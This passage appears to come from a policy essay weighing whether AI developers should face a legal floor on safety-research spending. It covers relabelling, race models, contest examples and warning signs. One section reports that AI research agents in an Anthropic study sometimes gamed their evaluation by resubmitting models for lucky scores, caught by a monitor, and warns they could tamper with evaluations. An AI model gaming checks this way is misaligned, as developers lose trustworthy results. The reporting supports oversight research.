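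Companies did more research, but they also relabelled other spending as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a large increase in reported research spending and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the reported total. In an earlier summary, they described companies moving administrative expenses into the research category. They also estimated that doubling real research spending would raise a company's productivity by 9 percent.

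A 10 percent floor would have required Anthropic to spend $970 million on safety research in the first half of 2026. If developers relabelled at the same rate, about $235 million of that would not have been safety research. Raising the floor to 13.2 percent would make up the difference, but developers that reported honestly would then have to spend more on actual safety research than those that relabelled.

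Relabelling could be worse in AI, because dividing a training run between safety and product work is harder than telling an office lease from a laboratory. But a regulator would have only a handful of developers to check, and its evaluators could read their computer logs. The penalty for narrowly missing a floor can also be smaller than under the Chinese threshold. If the penalty is 125 percent of the shortfall, a developer that is $1 million short owes $1.25 million, so it has much less to gain from a small lie than the Chinese company with $10 million at stake. A rule that banned a developer from releasing models whenever it missed the floor would recreate the Chinese problem, because even a small shortfall would carry a large penalty.

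Chen, Liu and colleagues' study is also relevant to the choice between a spending floor and a tax credit. In their simulations, rewards with a threshold worked better than ordinary tax credits when relabelling was common.

### What race models predict

Insurers and Indian manufacturers weren't racing to build a dangerous technology. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that are. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, *P*, and safety, *S*:

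*performance = B × P^β*

*safety = A × S^α / performance^θ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra compute helps. The most important number, *θ*, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The safety figure is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every company suffers a loss.

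In this model, cheaper compute makes two identical companies less safe if *θ* is greater than *α/β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 2. If a company doubles its compute for both performance and safety, its performance rises by 41 percent. The extra safety compute alone would raise the odds of avoiding a disaster by 41 percent, but the higher performance halves them. Odds that start at 4 to 1 therefore fall to about 2.8 to 1, which lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster from 80 to 74 percent. Companies could shift more compute to safety, but competition stops them from shifting enough. If *θ* were 0.5, the same doubling would make the company safer.

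Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them mathematically. The model also assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a spending floor to a general subsidy for compute, because a subsidy makes both performance and safety cheaper, while a floor makes a developer spend more on safety for each dollar it spends on other research.

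Better safety methods can increase risk too, if companies respond by releasing a more dangerous model. Suppose a developer would lose $150 billion in an accident and can release one of two models. The safer model earns $1 billion with a 0.1 percent chance of an accident, for an expected gain of $850 million. The riskier one earns $3 billion with a 2 percent chance, for an expected gain of zero, so the developer chooses the safer model. Then researchers discover a safeguard that halves both risks. The expected gain rises to $925 million for the safer model and $1.5 billion for the riskier one, so the developer releases the riskier model, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.1 to 1 percent.

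A company might also react to such a discovery by spending less on safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, companies that believe safety is easy to achieve think they need to invest less in it. A spending floor limits that response, but stopping a developer from choosing the bold model requires liability or a rule about releases.

Jensen and colleagues review earlier models in which public information can help. In one, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing companies' capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

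### A contest between two developers

Suppose developer A has a fixed research budget of $12 billion and developer B has one of $8 billion. Neither would do any safety work without a floor, and performance is proportional to the money left after safety spending. Under Jensen and colleagues' contest rule, A's chance of winning is its share of the two developers' combined spending on performance.

| Who must meet the floor | A's performance spending | B's performance spending | A's chance of winning |
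|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | $12 billion | $8 billion | 60% |
| Both, at 10 percent | $10.8 billion | $7.2 billion | 60% |
| Both, at one third | $8 billion | $5.3 billion | 60% |
| Only A, at 10 percent | $10.8 billion | $8 billion | 57% |
| Only A, at one third | $8 billion | $8 billion | 50% |

An equal floor cuts both developers' performance spending by the same proportion, so their odds of winning don't change. If A had already been spending 10 percent on safety, a 10 percent floor for both would raise A's chance of winning from 57 to 60 percent, because B would lose the advantage of spending less on safety.

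B might escape the floor because it is abroad or its sales are too low for California's revenue test. If winning is worth $100 billion, a 10 percent floor that covers only A costs A about $2.6 billion in expected winnings, and a floor of one third costs it $10 billion. A would have good reason to lobby against the law or move its research.

A spending floor that covers only one developer can still reduce risk. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, and the chance is 10 percent if the winner spends nothing on safety and 5 percent if it spends a tenth. The overall risk is 10 percent with no floor, 5 percent if a 10 percent floor covers both developers, and 7.1 percent if it covers only A. But raising the floor for A alone can increase the overall risk. If moving A from a tenth to one third cuts its own risk only from 5 to 4.5 percent, the overall risk rises to 7.25 percent, because the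 developer that does no safety work now wins half the time. If the loser can also cause a disaster, the change in the odds of winning matters less, and A's extra safety work is more likely to be worthwhile.

These examples hold research budgets fixed. Developers under an equal floor could instead raise more money and bring their spending on performance back to its old level, which would produce more safety research but no slowdown.

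### Spending is not a result

The health insurance rule supports the objection that a spending floor regulates effort instead of results. Insurers moved towards the required ratio, but economists couldn't tell whether patients were better off.

Supporters of a spending floor can reply that catastrophes are too rare to show which developers are careful, whereas an auditor can check spending every year.

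That reply works for catastrophes but is weak for failures that researchers can already test. For example, a regulator can measure how often a model lies under pressure or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a document. It could set a standard for those failures directly, using secret tests so that developers can't train for them, and would have little need to dictate spending. A spending floor is easiest to justify for work whose results nobody can yet measure, but wasted money is also hardest to detect in that work.

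Evaluators could at least check whether the safety research affects decisions. Over two years, a serious safety programme should sometimes lead a developer to delay a release, retrain a model or abandon a project.

### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a spending floor meant to make the AI race safer might also speed it up. Jensen and colleagues allow for cases in which making a system safer reduces its performance little or not at all, and give the example of self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are both capable and safe. A floor changes little in such a market because developers would do the safety work anyway.

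It also gives developers a reason to choose safety projects for their commercial value. In the contest above, suppose both developers must spend 10 percent on safety, but A picks projects where half of that money also improves performance. A's effective performance spending rises from $10.8 billion to $11.4 billion, and its chance of winning rises from 60 to 61 percent. If B copies A, A's chance returns to 60 percent, but both developers have recovered half of the performance spending that the floor was supposed to take away.

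Counting only the extra cost of a project's safety work reduces this problem. Excluding every project with commercial value would go too far, because training a model not to deceive its users makes it safer even if that also appeals to customers. Such a project is worth counting when its safety work reduces risk by more than the added performance increases it. An evaluator can judge this for a particular project, but a statute can't settle it in advance.

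### Whether compute can replace scarce researchers

A spending floor is less likely to mostly raise the pay of existing safety researchers if AI systems can do some of the research, because developers could then get more research done by buying compute.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents kept improving their methods for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluation rejected methods that significantly reduced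 the small model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

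The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the model that ran the agents. The results show that agents can search cheaply through many possible fixes, but not that they are better researchers than people.

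An early test on a more powerful model was also promising. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

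A 10 percent floor would have required Anthropic to spend an extra $264 million on safety compute in early 2026. At $4 an hour per agent, that could run about 15,000 such agents day and night for six months, so money is unlikely to be the limit for this work. Developers would run out of failures with good tests long before they ran out of money, and in the study people design those tests. When a failure is new or rare, agents have no test to improve against. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes.

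A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a better score by chance. None of these attempts counted towards the reported results, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that an agent more determined to score well could tamper with the evaluation.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could mislead a developer even if the agents doing it are honest. Much safety research involves judgments that are hard to check, so the results could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then release its next model with false confidence. More spending could make this worse if it produced research faster than people could review it.

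The study weakens the objection that a spending floor would only raise salaries, but mainly for work on well-understood failures. A floor should therefore reserve some money for people who design new tests and check the agents' work. California's proposed cap on AI-driven research would also need an exception for safety research, or developers might be unable to use some of the agents' cheap labour.

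### Signs that a floor is failing

The insurers and large Indian companies began to change their behaviour in the first year, so two years should be enough to see how developers respond to a floor. A regulator could look for these signs:

| Warning sign | Figures the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| Developers that spent more than the floor cut back towards it | Each developer's safety share in the year before the law |
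| Safety spending rises, but the same people are doing the same projects | Project lists and staff assignments from before and after |
| Spending rises, but the amount of research doesn't | Average pay, researcher hours, and compute used by people and agents |
| Most of the new money goes to failures that already have public tests | Spending by type of failure |
| Safety findings never delay or change a release | Records of release decisions |
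| New models fail the same secret tests as often as old ones | Repeated tests by outside evaluators |
| Research moves to companies the floor doesn't cover | Research spending and compute at covered and uncovered companies |

The first two signs require figures from before the floor takes effect. If a law starts in January 2028, developers should have to report their 2027 spending under the law's definition, and an evaluator should check a sample of projects. Otherwise, a developer could relabel existing work as safety work in its first report and appear to have complied all along.

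Some of the signs can mislead. A model may fail more tests because it is more capable of doing harm, so evaluators should run the same tests on older models for comparison. Average pay may rise because a developer has hired better researchers. A regulator should worry more if pay rises at every developer while the numbers of researchers and experiments stay flat.

The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. If developers are cutting back to the floor, the state can raise it. If evaluators reject a quarter of claimed spending, about the rate of relabelling in China, raising the floor would mostly produce more relabelling. The state should then move part of the required money into an independent research fund. If salaries are absorbing the money, raising the floor more slowly and offering grants to train new researchers would help more. If research is moving to companies the rule doesn't cover,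 legislators should extend the floor to those companies before raising it for anyone else.
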